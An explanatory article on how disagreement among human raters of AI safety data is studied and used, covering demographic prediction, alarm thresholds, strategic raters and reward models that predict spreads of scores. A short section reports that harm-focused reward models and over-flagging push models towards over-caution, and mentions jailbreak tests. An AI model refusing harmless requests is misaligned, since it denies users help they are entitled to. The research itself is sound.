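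The wording of the question also mattered. On a scale from 0 to 4, White raters put harm to themselves at 0.70 on average and harm to others at 1.04, while Black raters averaged 1.09 and 1.23. Asking about other people roughly halved the gap between the groups, and White raters' estimate of harm to others came close to the harm Black raters reported for themselves. A developer with a narrow pool of raters may therefore learn something by asking them to consider other people, although nobody asked these raters about any particular group.

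### Reasons that fixed categories miss

DIVE's raters could mark an image as biased, violent or explicit, and add a comment. In "Just a strange pic", Wang and colleagues read the 5,372 comments to see what the categories had left out. One image showed a sleeping man covered in red paint. Most of its raters marked it as violent, but their comments gave different reasons. Some saw a man covered in blood. Others knew from the prompt that the red was paint and worried that someone without the prompt would take it for blood.

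Many comments described feelings that the form had no category for. Fear was the most common, with 233 mentions, often about images the commenter didn't consider harmful. Another 168 comments expressed confusion. Distorted faces disturbed people, and some saw the distortion as a sign of pain, whereas a developer would normally treat it as a defect in image quality. Raters also judged the intention behind the prompt, although they had been told to concentrate on the image. One found an image harmless but wrote that "the prompt definitely is" harmful.

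A GPT-4o classifier found moral language in 24% of the comments, compared with 7% of the prompts and none of the task instructions. Comments about protecting others from harm, or about purity and disgust, were more common on images that raters disagreed about. This suggests that some disagreement about safety comes from moral concerns that the task instructions didn't mention.

The comments partly support two opposing views. Complaints about distorted hands or images that don't match their prompts are mostly about quality, which fits the noise view, and they should become rarer as image models improve. Complaints about stereotypes are closer to value errors. A high harm score may reflect either kind of complaint, so the ratings alone can't separate them. But only 17% of ratings came with a comment, and a third of raters never wrote one, so the comments may not represent the rater pool.

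### Inferring the rules that raters follow

Comments are costly to collect, and people often can't explain their own decisions accurately. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, instead infer a rater's reasons from the labels alone. Their Annotator Policy Models work as follows:

1. A language model draws up a list of concepts that bear on safety, such as a mention of a weapon or a chatbot asking a follow-up question.
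2. Software records which concepts each text contains. It records only that a concept is present and makes no judgment about whether it is harmful.
3. An algorithm looks for short rules that reproduce one rater's labels, such as "unsafe if the text contains both A and B". Any matching rule makes the text unsafe, and a text that matches no rule counts as safe.
4. The researchers compare two raters' rules and list those that only one of them appears to follow.

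In a second version, the algorithm gives each concept a weight and marks a text unsafe if the total weight reaches a threshold. In both versions, a concept can only count towards "unsafe".

**AI raters.** Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on labels from five language models. Any two of these models disagreed on roughly 10% to 20% of the responses in one safety dataset. Across two datasets, the inferred rules correctly predicted 71% to 83% of each model's labels. The team then told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules differed in just that way. The method can therefore recover a known difference between AI raters, but this difference was much simpler than most differences between people.

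The team then applied the method to the people who rated the DICES conversations, and compared each person's rules with rules inferred from the expert labels. Some raters had called a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded well. These raters had misunderstood the task, which was to judge only the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labeled these examples safe, but Oesterling and colleagues think the objections have merit and attribute the disagreement to the policy, which doesn't cover such cases.

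The first finding is a problem for perspectivists who treat a pattern of dissent as proof of a perspective. A rater who misreads the instructions on the first item will probably misread them on the rest, so their dissent will be systematic too. A developer has to know what the dissent is about before deciding whether to correct the rater, clarify the policy or reconsider the values behind it. The last two are hard to separate, because clarifying an ambiguous policy usually means choosing between values.

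Oesterling and colleagues also inferred rules from the majority label within each demographic group and compared them with rules inferred from the overall majority. Most groups had distinct rules that identified conversations the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. These rules accounted for more of the disagreements in smaller groups than in the largest ones, such as women and White raters, whose views already strongly influence the overall vote.

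Some of the group rules have little evidence behind them. In one conversation, the chatbot appeared to recommend tea for a cough. Raters with a college education called the response unsafe, while those with a high school education or less called it safe. The rule that captured this difference had four conditions, including misinformation in the conversation and a refusal by the chatbot. With only 350 conversations in the data, a rule that specific may describe a single exchange rather than a general standard. Oesterling and colleagues warn against using group rules to predict what any individual thinks.

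One proposal is to add the special rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's rules, so that one group's objection would be enough to classify a response as unsafe. Each added group could then only make the policy stricter. This would not help a group that finds a flagged response harmless, for instance because its members use a supposedly offensive word among friends. Because each group's rules come from a vote within the group, they also omit the views of dissenters within it.

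### Whether demographic traits predict ratings

Using groups to represent dissenters makes sense only if group membership helps predict how people rate. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) make the main objection to this assumption in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets, including DICES, in which 2,614 people gave about 147,000 ratings of how safe, offensive, polite, intimate or positive a text was. They then trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings from the text alone, from the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, from the text with a rater ID, or from all of these.

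When the model predicted how raters it had already seen would judge new texts, their demographic traits helped a little and their identification numbers helped much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the identification numbers alone. For raters it had never seen, demographic traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

To find the reason, Orlikowski and colleagues compared familiar raters who had a unique combination of traits with those whose combination was common. Traits improved predictions mainly for the raters with unique combinations and brought no consistent gain for the others. The model had apparently used unusual profiles to identify individuals and had learned very little about how groups rate.

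PluriHarms gives similar evidence with a richer set of traits. Li and colleagues used a language model to write requests ranging from harmless to plainly dangerous, then selected 150, favoring the middle of the range. One borderline request asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm. A hundred people each rated all 150 requests for harm from 0 to 100. Features of the request explained 27% of the variation in the ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Li and colleagues argue that traits couldn't have explained much, because most of the variation was between requests rather than between people.

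The rater traits that most strongly predicted higher harm ratings were previous experience of toxic behavior online and frequent use of social media. Race and income had no significant effect by themselves. A rater's experiences may therefore predict their ratings better than the categories on a recruitment form do.

Perspectivists have a good reply to the objection, because the same studies show that individuals are consistent. In *Beyond Demographics*, models given the rater's identity also came closer to the real spread of opinion on texts that divided people. In PluriHarms, when GPT-4.1 was given 100 of one person's ratings, it predicted that person's ratings of the other 50 requests with an average error of about 20 points, compared with 25 points when it was given the group's average ratings instead. If dissent were only noise, a person's past ratings would not have helped. Consistent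 dissenters may still be wrong, however, and the PluriHarms raters judged requests without seeing any chatbot's response, so their ratings don't show where a model misbehaves.

Group differences can matter even when they predict individual ratings poorly. In DIVE, a Black rater often did not score an image as more harmful than a White rater did. Yet on some images the difference between the groups was large enough to reverse a panel's verdict, as it could have been for the lynching-tree conversation. A developer recruiting a panel needs to know about such cases.

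The evidence on traits is also mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite an earlier model of target-group ratings in which demographic information helped more than rater identity. Their own raters all lived in the United States, and they tested only four traits. Cultural differences between countries, or attitudes closely related to the task, might predict ratings better than those traits did.

Their result counts most against attempts to simulate missing raters. A cheap way to do this is to describe a group to an AI model and ask it to rate on the group's behalf. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small version of Google's Gemma model. Its scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.23 with the groups' own scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. Larger models may do better, but a description of a group contains little of the information that made individual raters predictable. Developers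 who want to know what absent people would object to will probably have to recruit them and keep each person's ratings separate.

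## The view that dissent is a warning worth checking

Someone who treats dissent as a warning doesn't have to decide in advance whether the dissenter is right, or what the developer owes them. The dissent only has to make a value error likely enough to justify a second look. That is the case when:

chance of a value error × cost of missing it > cost of the check

Dissents can be worth checking even if 19 out of 20 are wrong. If each check takes a reviewer five minutes, finding one error takes 100 minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile as long as missing an error would be worse than losing 100 minutes of work. That is clearly true of a demeaning reply that a chatbot will repeat to many users, but not of an answer that is slightly too long.

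### Why a few raters may see what most miss

A rater may belong to the target group, the people whom a text or model output may demean or harm. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that these people are usually well placed to judge such harm, because they would suffer it and are the most likely to have encountered it before.

Dissenting raters may have more at stake than the majority, which a vote doesn't measure. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users gain a little, but low-income students may not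 learn how they could afford college.

Other dissenters know a relevant fact or have checked more carefully, for instance by looking up the drug dose that an answer recommends. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes such a case among AI agents discussing a brain scan. The radiologist agent correctly reported enlarged ventricles, but the cardiologist and internist agents called them normal. The system followed the majority, although it could have looked at the scan again. Checking dissent can't catch an error that the whole panel misses, as in another case from the audit where every agent gave the same wrong answer.

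### Predicting the target group's ratings

A panel of five often includes nobody from the target group, and then their objection never appears in the data. Fleisig and colleagues built a system to predict it. They used social media comments that five raters each had scored from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). The system works as follows:

1. A language model reads a comment and names the groups that it may harm.
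2. A second language model reads the comment together with a short description of one rater, covering traits such as age, race and politics and the rater's experience of toxic content online. It predicts the score that this rater would give.
3. The system selects the raters who belong to the predicted target group and combines their predicted scores.
4. If the target group's predicted view differs from the majority's, the developer can treat the comment as possibly mislabeled or send it to a human moderator.

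The table shows the average size of the prediction errors, with and without information about the raters. Variance measures how much the scores for one comment differ.

| Prediction | Text only | With rater information |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's score | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Average score for a comment | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Variance among a comment's raters | 1.16 | 0.78 |
| One target-group member's score | 0.89 | 0.73 |
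| Average score in the target group | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Variance within the target group | 1.69 | 1.22 |

Rater information cut the error for variance by a third, making it much easier to predict which comments would divide people. The most useful single item was the rater's opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem, followed closely by race. Together, those two items and the rater's use of social media worked as well as the full set of demographic traits.

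Adding an identification number for each rater didn't help, although *Beyond Demographics* later found such numbers more useful than traits. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their language model made poor use of arbitrary numbers. An earlier system had used them successfully on the same data, so the two findings may conflict less than they seem to.

The system had trouble naming the target group. On 100 comments that the researchers labeled by hand, it named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and got the list at least partly right 81% of the time. When it names the wrong group, it relies on the wrong raters. On comments that the target group did find offensive, its predictions of the group's scores were off by 0.80 points on average, or a fifth of the scale.

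These results show that a model can partly predict which items are contested and how the target group will rate them, but not that such items lead to harm later. The researchers compared predicted and actual ratings of comments written by people. They didn't train a chatbot on the majority's labels to see whether its faults appeared where the target group had disagreed, and they didn't measure how many flagged comments a moderator would agree were mislabeled.

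### When the minority answer is surprisingly popular

Fleisig's system needs data about thousands of raters. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that can find a correct minority on a single question without information about who the voters are. Each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

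Suppose 100 people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60 say yes. Most of them know only that it is a large, historic city, and they expect 85% of people to agree. The 40 who say no know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many people get this wrong, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is therefore 79% for "yes" (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 70) and 21% for "no". Because "no" actually received 40%, it is the surprisingly popular answer, and in this case also the correct one.

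To explain why this works, Prelec and colleagues compare the actual world, where 60% of people say yes, with an imaginary one where Philadelphia is the capital and 90% say yes. The majority says yes in both worlds, so a majority vote can't be used to tell them apart. People aren't sure which world they are in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. The actual 60% is therefore lower than the average prediction, which shows that "yes" is wrong.

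The surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The art questions are the most similar to rating for harm. Expensive works are rare, so a person who is unsure can sensibly guess that a work is cheap. But a majority vote counts this shared assumption once for every voter. The average art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work in the right price range, while a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

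Harmful outputs are usually rare, so an unsure rater can sensibly guess that an output is fine. When the question has a correct answer, this is a good reason to act on "harmful" votes well before they reach a majority.

The rule is much harder to apply to value judgments, because its proof assumes that one answer is best given the available evidence. Suppose 30% of raters find a joke demeaning, and everyone correctly predicts 30%. Neither answer is surprisingly popular, so the rule doesn't support the objection, however reasonable it is. If everyone had predicted 15%, the rule would select "demeaning", but that would show only that people had underestimated how many raters found the joke demeaning.

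The rule could still help with the factual parts of a value judgment. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study mainly of AI judges, separates what a judge notices in an answer from how much weight the judge gives it. The AI judges often agreed about an answer's attributes but reached different overall verdicts. Raters can be right or wrong about whether an answer contains a false medical claim, but there may be no correct view on whether it is cautious enough. A developer could ask raters for predictions on the factual questions, but five raters would be too few because each vote changes the result by 20 percentage points.

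### What an alarm catches

A simpler approach is to send an output to a reviewer whenever enough raters flag it as harmful. To illustrate the trade-off with invented rates, suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are value errors. Five raters judge every output independently, and each flags a value error 30% of the time and a sound output 5% of the time.

The chance that at least one rater flags a given error is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. For a sound output, the chance is 23%, as in the earlier panel example.

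| Flags needed to raise an alarm | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17 | 222 | 7% |
| Two | 9 | 22 | 30% |
| Three (a majority) | 3 | 1 | 74% |

Most of the outputs that a majority of raters flag are errors, but a majority vote misses 17 of the 20 errors. If one rater's flag is enough to trigger a review, raters catch 17 errors and a reviewer has to check about 240 outputs. Checking the same number at random would find about five errors.

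A single flag is still weak evidence. An output with exactly one flag has a 3.5% chance of being an error, compared with 2% for outputs in general. With exactly two flags, the chance is 23%. Lowering the threshold from two flags to one catches about seven more errors but adds about 207 checks. At five minutes per check, finding each extra error takes more than two hours of a reviewer's time. That may be worthwhile for a serious harm, but it is too long to spend finding a minor one.

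The table also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error. If the reviewer notices only 30% of errors, as the raters do, the one-flag rule leads to five confirmed errors instead of 17. A second look helps little unless the reviewer has more time, better evidence or more relevant experience than the panel.

### Raters who miss the same things

Real raters often share blind spots, and the same harmless outputs can make several of them suspicious. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

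effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of raters and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Five raters count as five independent votes if φ is 0, but as only one if φ is 1.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on this and two similar tasks. This estimate is rough because Kohli sampled from pooled labels and couldn't follow individual people. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, judged against the majority of 100 people.

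The alarm example changes considerably if the raters' flags are correlated. Suppose each rater flags half of the errors 50% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Suppose also that a tenth of the sound outputs look suspicious, and that each rater flags these 32% of the time and the rest 2% of the time. The average rates are still 30% for errors and 5% for sound outputs, but five raters are now worth only about three independent ones.

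| Panel and flags needed | Independent raters | Correlated raters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 raters, one flag | 17 errors, 222 false alarms | 14 errors, 168 false alarms |
| 5 raters, two flags | 9 errors, 22 false alarms | 9 errors, 54 false alarms |
| 5 raters, three flags | 3 errors, 1 false alarm | 5 errors, 19 false alarms |
| 20 raters, four flags | 18 errors, 16 false alarms | 11 errors, 91 false alarms |

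Requiring a second flag filters out fewer false alarms when raters are correlated, because two people who react to the same suspicious word provide little more evidence than one. The correlation raises the two-flag rule's false alarms from 22 to 54. If all five raters always gave the same answer, every threshold would catch six errors and raise 49 false alarms, just as a single rater would.

### How many raters are needed

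The number of flags needed for an alarm should rise with the size of the panel. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows that as a panel of AI advisers grows, the chance that each side has at least two members approaches 100%. The same is true of human panels with fixed error rates. With the independent rates above, 64% of sound outputs would get at least one flag from a panel of 20 raters, so a one-flag rule would send most of the dataset to the reviewer.

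If the 20 raters are independent and the developer requires four flags, the rule catches 18 errors and raises 16 false alarms, which is far better than any rule for five raters. With correlated raters, the same rule catches 11 errors and raises 91 false alarms. Extra raters therefore help most when they bring knowledge or experience that the panel lacks.

A developer can also save money by using a large panel only for disputed outputs. In the independent example, five raters could judge all 1,000 outputs, and 15 more could judge only those with at least one flag. Requiring four flags in total would catch about 15 errors with 11 false alarms. The two rounds would take about 8,600 ratings, compared with 20,000 if all 20 raters judged everything.

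Simulations based on real ratings suggest that the usual three to five raters are often too few. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied how many ratings a developer needs to tell a good model from a slightly worse one. They resampled real ratings to simulate one model that matched human raters and another with some of its responses randomly altered. Earlier simulations treated every rating as independent, even though one person usually rates many items and brings the same habits to each. The new simulations tracked individual raters or batches that shared the same raters.

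This raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for the DICES conversations and from 9 to 20 for a set of social media comments, on one measure of how closely a model matches the spread of human ratings. The simulations went no higher than 100, so the true figure for DICES may be larger. Matching the majority label took fewer raters per item, as in the *Forest vs Tree* simulations. One rater per item was best for the social media comments, although the total number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500.

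These figures are for comparing two models across a whole dataset. The number of raters needed to catch individual value errors depends instead on how often raters notice such errors, how often they raise false alarms and how correlated their judgments are. A developer could estimate these rates by having experts and target-group members carefully check a random sample of outputs, including some that nobody flagged.

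### Reviewer overload

Checking every dissent can require an impractical amount of work. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts in HateXplain, or about 7,500 posts. Each post had only three raters, so a two-to-one split could mean that one rater applied a different standard or misread the post.

Reviewers can start with the most informative dissents, which may be those from raters who rarely dissent. Dissent rates can vary widely. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, a study of arguments with unstated premises, the most frequent dissenter among five raters disagreed with the majority of the other four up to twelve times as often as the least frequent one.

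Suppose two raters each notice 30% of value errors, but one wrongly flags 1% of sound outputs and the other 12%. If 2% of outputs are errors, a flag from the first rater is right 38% of the time, and a flag from the second only 5% of the time. However, developers usually have to estimate false-alarm rates from disagreement with the majority. This makes systematic dissenters look unreliable, as happens in Dawid and Skene's method. A developer should check a sample of a frequent dissenter's flags before giving them less weight.

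Reviewers can also deal with many similar dissents at once. For instance, a reviewer who clarified the policy on chatbots' follow-up questions could settle all the objections about such questions that Oesterling and colleagues found.

### Over-cautious models

If a developer treated every flag as proof of harm, the model would learn to avoid many harmless answers. In the example with five independent raters, the one-flag rule would mark 23% of harmless answers as harmful.

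A reward model trained only to avoid harm can fail to recognize helpful answers, as an experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. They trained one model on comparisons in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and another on comparisons in which raters had chosen the less harmful one. They then tested both on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The harmlessness model preferred the harmful answer in 3.7% of cases, compared with 52.4% for the helpfulness model. But when the harmlessness model had to pick the more helpful of two answers to ordinary questions, it agreed with raters only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance.

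However, a reviewer can check a warning and leave the label unchanged if the objection is mistaken, so the false alarm doesn't affect what the model learns. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise recommend that, before releasing a model, developers read the answers on which preferences seem to conflict. Review protects against over-caution only if reviewers have enough time to reject bad flags, because hurried reviewers may find it safer to uphold them all.

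### Dissenters who want harmful output

Some dissenters want a chatbot to insult people or explain how to build a weapon. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous." This is a strong objection to giving every dissent weight in the training labels. It applies less to treating dissent as a warning, because a reviewer can read such a dissent and reject it.

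These raters also have little power over an alarm based on "harmful" flags. They can decline to flag a dangerous answer, but if one flag is enough to trigger the alarm, they can't cancel someone else's. They have more influence over a majority vote, where each "safe" vote can help outvote an objection.

When a few raters call an answer safe and most call it harmful, their dissent can also be useful, because it may reveal that a model refuses reasonable requests. As with perspectivism, the reviewer still needs another standard to tell the two kinds of dissenter apart.

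### Raters who misreport to gain influence

Raters may also lie about their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that raters can act strategically once they understand how the developer combines their answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard reward models in effect combine raters' preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the others.

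Raters can exploit the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. In a small example, five raters rank three answers, and an answer gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. Three raters honestly rank them A, B, C, and two honestly rank them B, A, C, so A wins with 8 points to B's 7. If the two who prefer B pretend to rank A last, A falls to 6 points and B wins with 7, although most raters prefer A.

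In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that one strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody else cares about. They also proved that any method that never rewards lying can, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction among k raters, or a fifth with five raters. As a partial remedy, they suggest estimating each rater's preferences separately and taking the median, which limits what anyone can gain by exaggerating. These proofs concern worst cases in a simplified model and don't show how often raters lie.

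Using dissent as a warning gives raters less reason to lie, because a false flag leads only to a review. A rater could still waste reviewers' time by submitting many false flags, in which case the developer would need to limit or sample that rater's flags.

Raters can also gain by hiding honest dissent. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that workers may misreport to increase their pay and influence. If a vendor removes people who often disagree with others, as the HelpSteer2 project did, raters have a reason to guess what the majority will say. Honest objections can then be lost before anyone can check them. Prelec and colleagues describe a payment scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, that rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory this makes honesty the best strategy, but raters would also have to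 predict other people's answers.

### The burden on target-group raters

The people best able to recognize a harm may also be hurt most by viewing it. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend that members of targeted communities rate hateful content about their communities, but warn that repeated exposure to slurs and threats is psychologically harmful. They call for fair pay, voluntary participation with clear content warnings, and mental health support as a minimum. They caution against treating a few raters as spokespeople for a whole community.

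*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesizes that prolonged psychological strain shifts people's preferences in a consistent direction, and that combining ratings from many strained raters would not remove the shift. The paper also describes how to test this. If the hypothesis is correct, overworking target-group raters would make their warnings less reliable.

Recruiting raters by group also requires collecting personal information. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a detailed enough profile could identify a rater, and that people may be in danger if they identify themselves as members of a group their country persecutes. They also found that three pieces of information predicted ratings as well as the full set of demographic traits, which suggests that developers can ask for less.

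Prediction could also reduce how much harmful material these raters have to see. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using their system to choose which texts most need a community's judgment, but warn against using it to replace recruiting people. This would spare raters many irrelevant items, but the remaining items would be more likely to concern their own group, so raters would still need pay and support that reflect the difficulty of the work.

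## What reward models and AI judges do with contested cases

A reviewer can check a dissenting rating only if some trace of it remains. Majority voting removes dissent from the labels, but a developer can instead train on every rating, so that the minority's choices influence the reward model's scores. Little is lost if training obscures dissent that is mostly noise, but if the dissent reflects a different perspective or warns of a value error, it matters whether the trained model still treats contested items differently from the rest.

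### How a severe loss for a few drops out of the ranking

A standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, meaning each answer's average win rate against the others, even when it is trained on every rating. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this assuming unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

In the proof, training adjusts each answer's score until the Bradley-Terry formula's predicted win rate for it, averaged over the other answers, matches its actual win rate. Raising a score raises the predicted win rate, so an answer that wins more often ends up with a higher score.

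The hypothetical college-advice chatbot shows what this leaves out. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families and 20% from low-income families. The chatbot can give only essay tips, add one line about the Pell Grant, or explain the grant in full. The benefits below are invented, and each user prefers whichever answer benefits them more.

| Answer | Benefit, high-income | Benefit, low-income | Average benefit | Average win rate | Reward score |
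|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips only | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 80% | 0.97 |
| Tips and one line on the grant | 9 | 30 | 13.2 | 50% | 0 |
| Full explanation of the grant | 8 | 50 | 16.4 | 20% | −0.97 |

The reward model ranks the answers in reverse order of their average benefit. With the answer it ranks highest, high-income users gain a point or two and low-income users lose up to 50. The scores would be the same if the loss were 500, because a comparison records which answer a user prefers but not by how much.

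The minority does affect the scores, since the gaps between them would be much wider if all users wanted essay tips alone. But reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot towards the highest-scoring answer, even when its lead is small.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that preference learning does rank answers by average benefit when hidden differences between raters spread the benefits of every answer in the same way. Random rating mistakes roughly meet this condition, which supports combining ratings when dissent is noise. The grant example doesn't meet it because the two groups' benefits differ much more for the full explanation (8 and 50) than for the essay tips (10 and 0). No method can recover average benefit in every case from comparisons alone, though numerical ratings make this possible if they actually measure benefit.

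### Standard reward models on contested pairs

The theorem describes an idealized model. To study real ones, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B, an open language model, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Some models learned from comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula. Others, trained only on HelpSteer2, learned to predict each answer's helpfulness score. The team trained each type once on combined labels and once on every rater's individual label. They also tested two much larger existing models, Skywork and Nemotron, on MultiPref.

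A model that reflected rater dissent would give two answers closer scores when raters disagreed about them. The score-predicting model trained on combined labels scored strongly contested pairs more like clear wins than like ties. Its average gap between the two answers was 1.57 points when raters agreed which was better, 1.34 when there were significant preferences on both sides, and 0.86 when most raters had called a tie.

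Zhang and colleagues also tried using the gap as a detector, treating a small gap as a sign of a strongly contested pair. They scored the detector by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of contested pairs caught against the share of agreed pairs wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off on the gap. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so a perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

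The models the team trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49, Skywork scored 0.49, and Nemotron scored 0.40. A score below 0.5 means contested pairs tended to have slightly larger gaps than agreed ones. Training on every rating instead of combined labels brought no consistent improvement.

One likely reason is that a single score can't distinguish indifference from conflict. Two answers should get equal scores if everyone finds them equally good, but also if half the raters strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, make a similar point about soft labels, which record the share of raters choosing each option. A Bradley-Terry model can reflect disagreement in these labels only by narrowing the gap between the two answers' scores. The gaps did narrow in their experiments, so the scores kept some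 information about dissent, but a narrow gap could also mean that raters saw little difference between the answers.

### Models that predict a spread of scores

Zhang and colleagues built two distributional reward models, which predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number. One of them, the mean-and-variance model, gives each answer a bell curve with its own average and width. The difference between two answers' scores also follows a bell curve, which the team divided into zones. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The share of the curve in each zone is the predicted share of raters who will give that label, and training brings the predicted shares closer to the real ones.

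For example, suppose two pairs of answers each have an average score difference of zero. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% significant preferences, split evenly between the two answers. A standard reward model would give both pairs the same gap of zero. The detector flags pairs whose average scores are close and whose score distributions are wide.

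The classification model needs numerical ratings, so the team could train it only on HelpSteer2. The model predicts what share of raters will give an answer each score from 1 to 5, then multiplies the share of 1s by the share of 5s. An even split between 1 and 5 gives 0.25, while unanimous 3s give 0.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
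| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' version | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, Zhang and colleagues' version | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Classification | – | 0.648 |

Zhang and colleagues' two models were about as good as the Bradley-Terry models at picking the answer that raters preferred, so they could detect disagreement with little loss of accuracy. Their ability to detect it is modest, however. Suppose 15% of pairs are strongly contested, as in HelpSteer2, and the best detector's suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width for contested and agreed pairs. A developer who reviewed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores would find that about 30% were contested, twice the rate in a random sample, but would still miss four-fifths of all contested pairs.

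Part of the older version's weakness may be mathematical. It learns only from which answer won, and Fang and colleagues show that such data can't determine the spread. With averages r and standard deviations s, the model predicts:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution

Doubling every average and standard deviation leaves all predictions unchanged. The fixed zones in Zhang and colleagues' version set a scale, which may help explain its better results.

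Fang and colleagues label whether each answer clears a low and a high bar for quality, which makes it possible to work out both the average and the spread of its score. If the bars are at −1 and 1, an answer with an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 16% chance of clearing the high one has an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. After training on MultiPref, models with these extra labels picked the better answer 78% to 82% of the time on a standard test, compared with 72% to 76% for models without them. Part of the gain may come from the fact that other AI models produced the extra labels. The test also measured accuracy, not whether the models could detect contested pairs.

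A bell curve also has only one peak, so it can't represent two opposing camps. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, instead draw 32 sample scores for each answer with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. The samples can form any shape. On HelpSteer2, they fell into separate clusters for:

- 37.6% of answers whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point
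- 55.5% of answers whose ratings differed by two points or more
- 63.2% of answers that received both low and high ratings

Clustered samples are somewhat more common where human raters disagree, but they are also common where raters nearly agree. Ratings differed by two points or more on 43% of all answers and on 53% of answers with clustered samples.

Even a perfect detector of contested pairs could be poor at detecting value errors, because most disagreement isn't about harm. In MultiPref, Wang and colleagues found that raters took opposite sides on 46% of pairs when judging overall preference, but agreed fully on 87% when judging harmlessness alone.

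Predicted spread may be more useful for checking a whole dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained mean-and-variance models on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons, and a mixture of the two. They calculated the share of variation in scores that came from differences between the answers themselves, rather than from the predicted spread around each answer. This share was 89% for helpfulness, 77% for harmlessness and 53% for the mixture. The drop showed that the mixed data combined conflicting standards, although the model had no information about which standard applied to each comparison.

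### How AI judges decide contested pairs

Developers often compare chatbots with an AI judge, a language model used in place of a human rater. Ideally, a judge would call a tie when people are likely to be divided. Zhang and colleagues gave one the pairs from both datasets and counted how often it named a winner:

| Human ratings of the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
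| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
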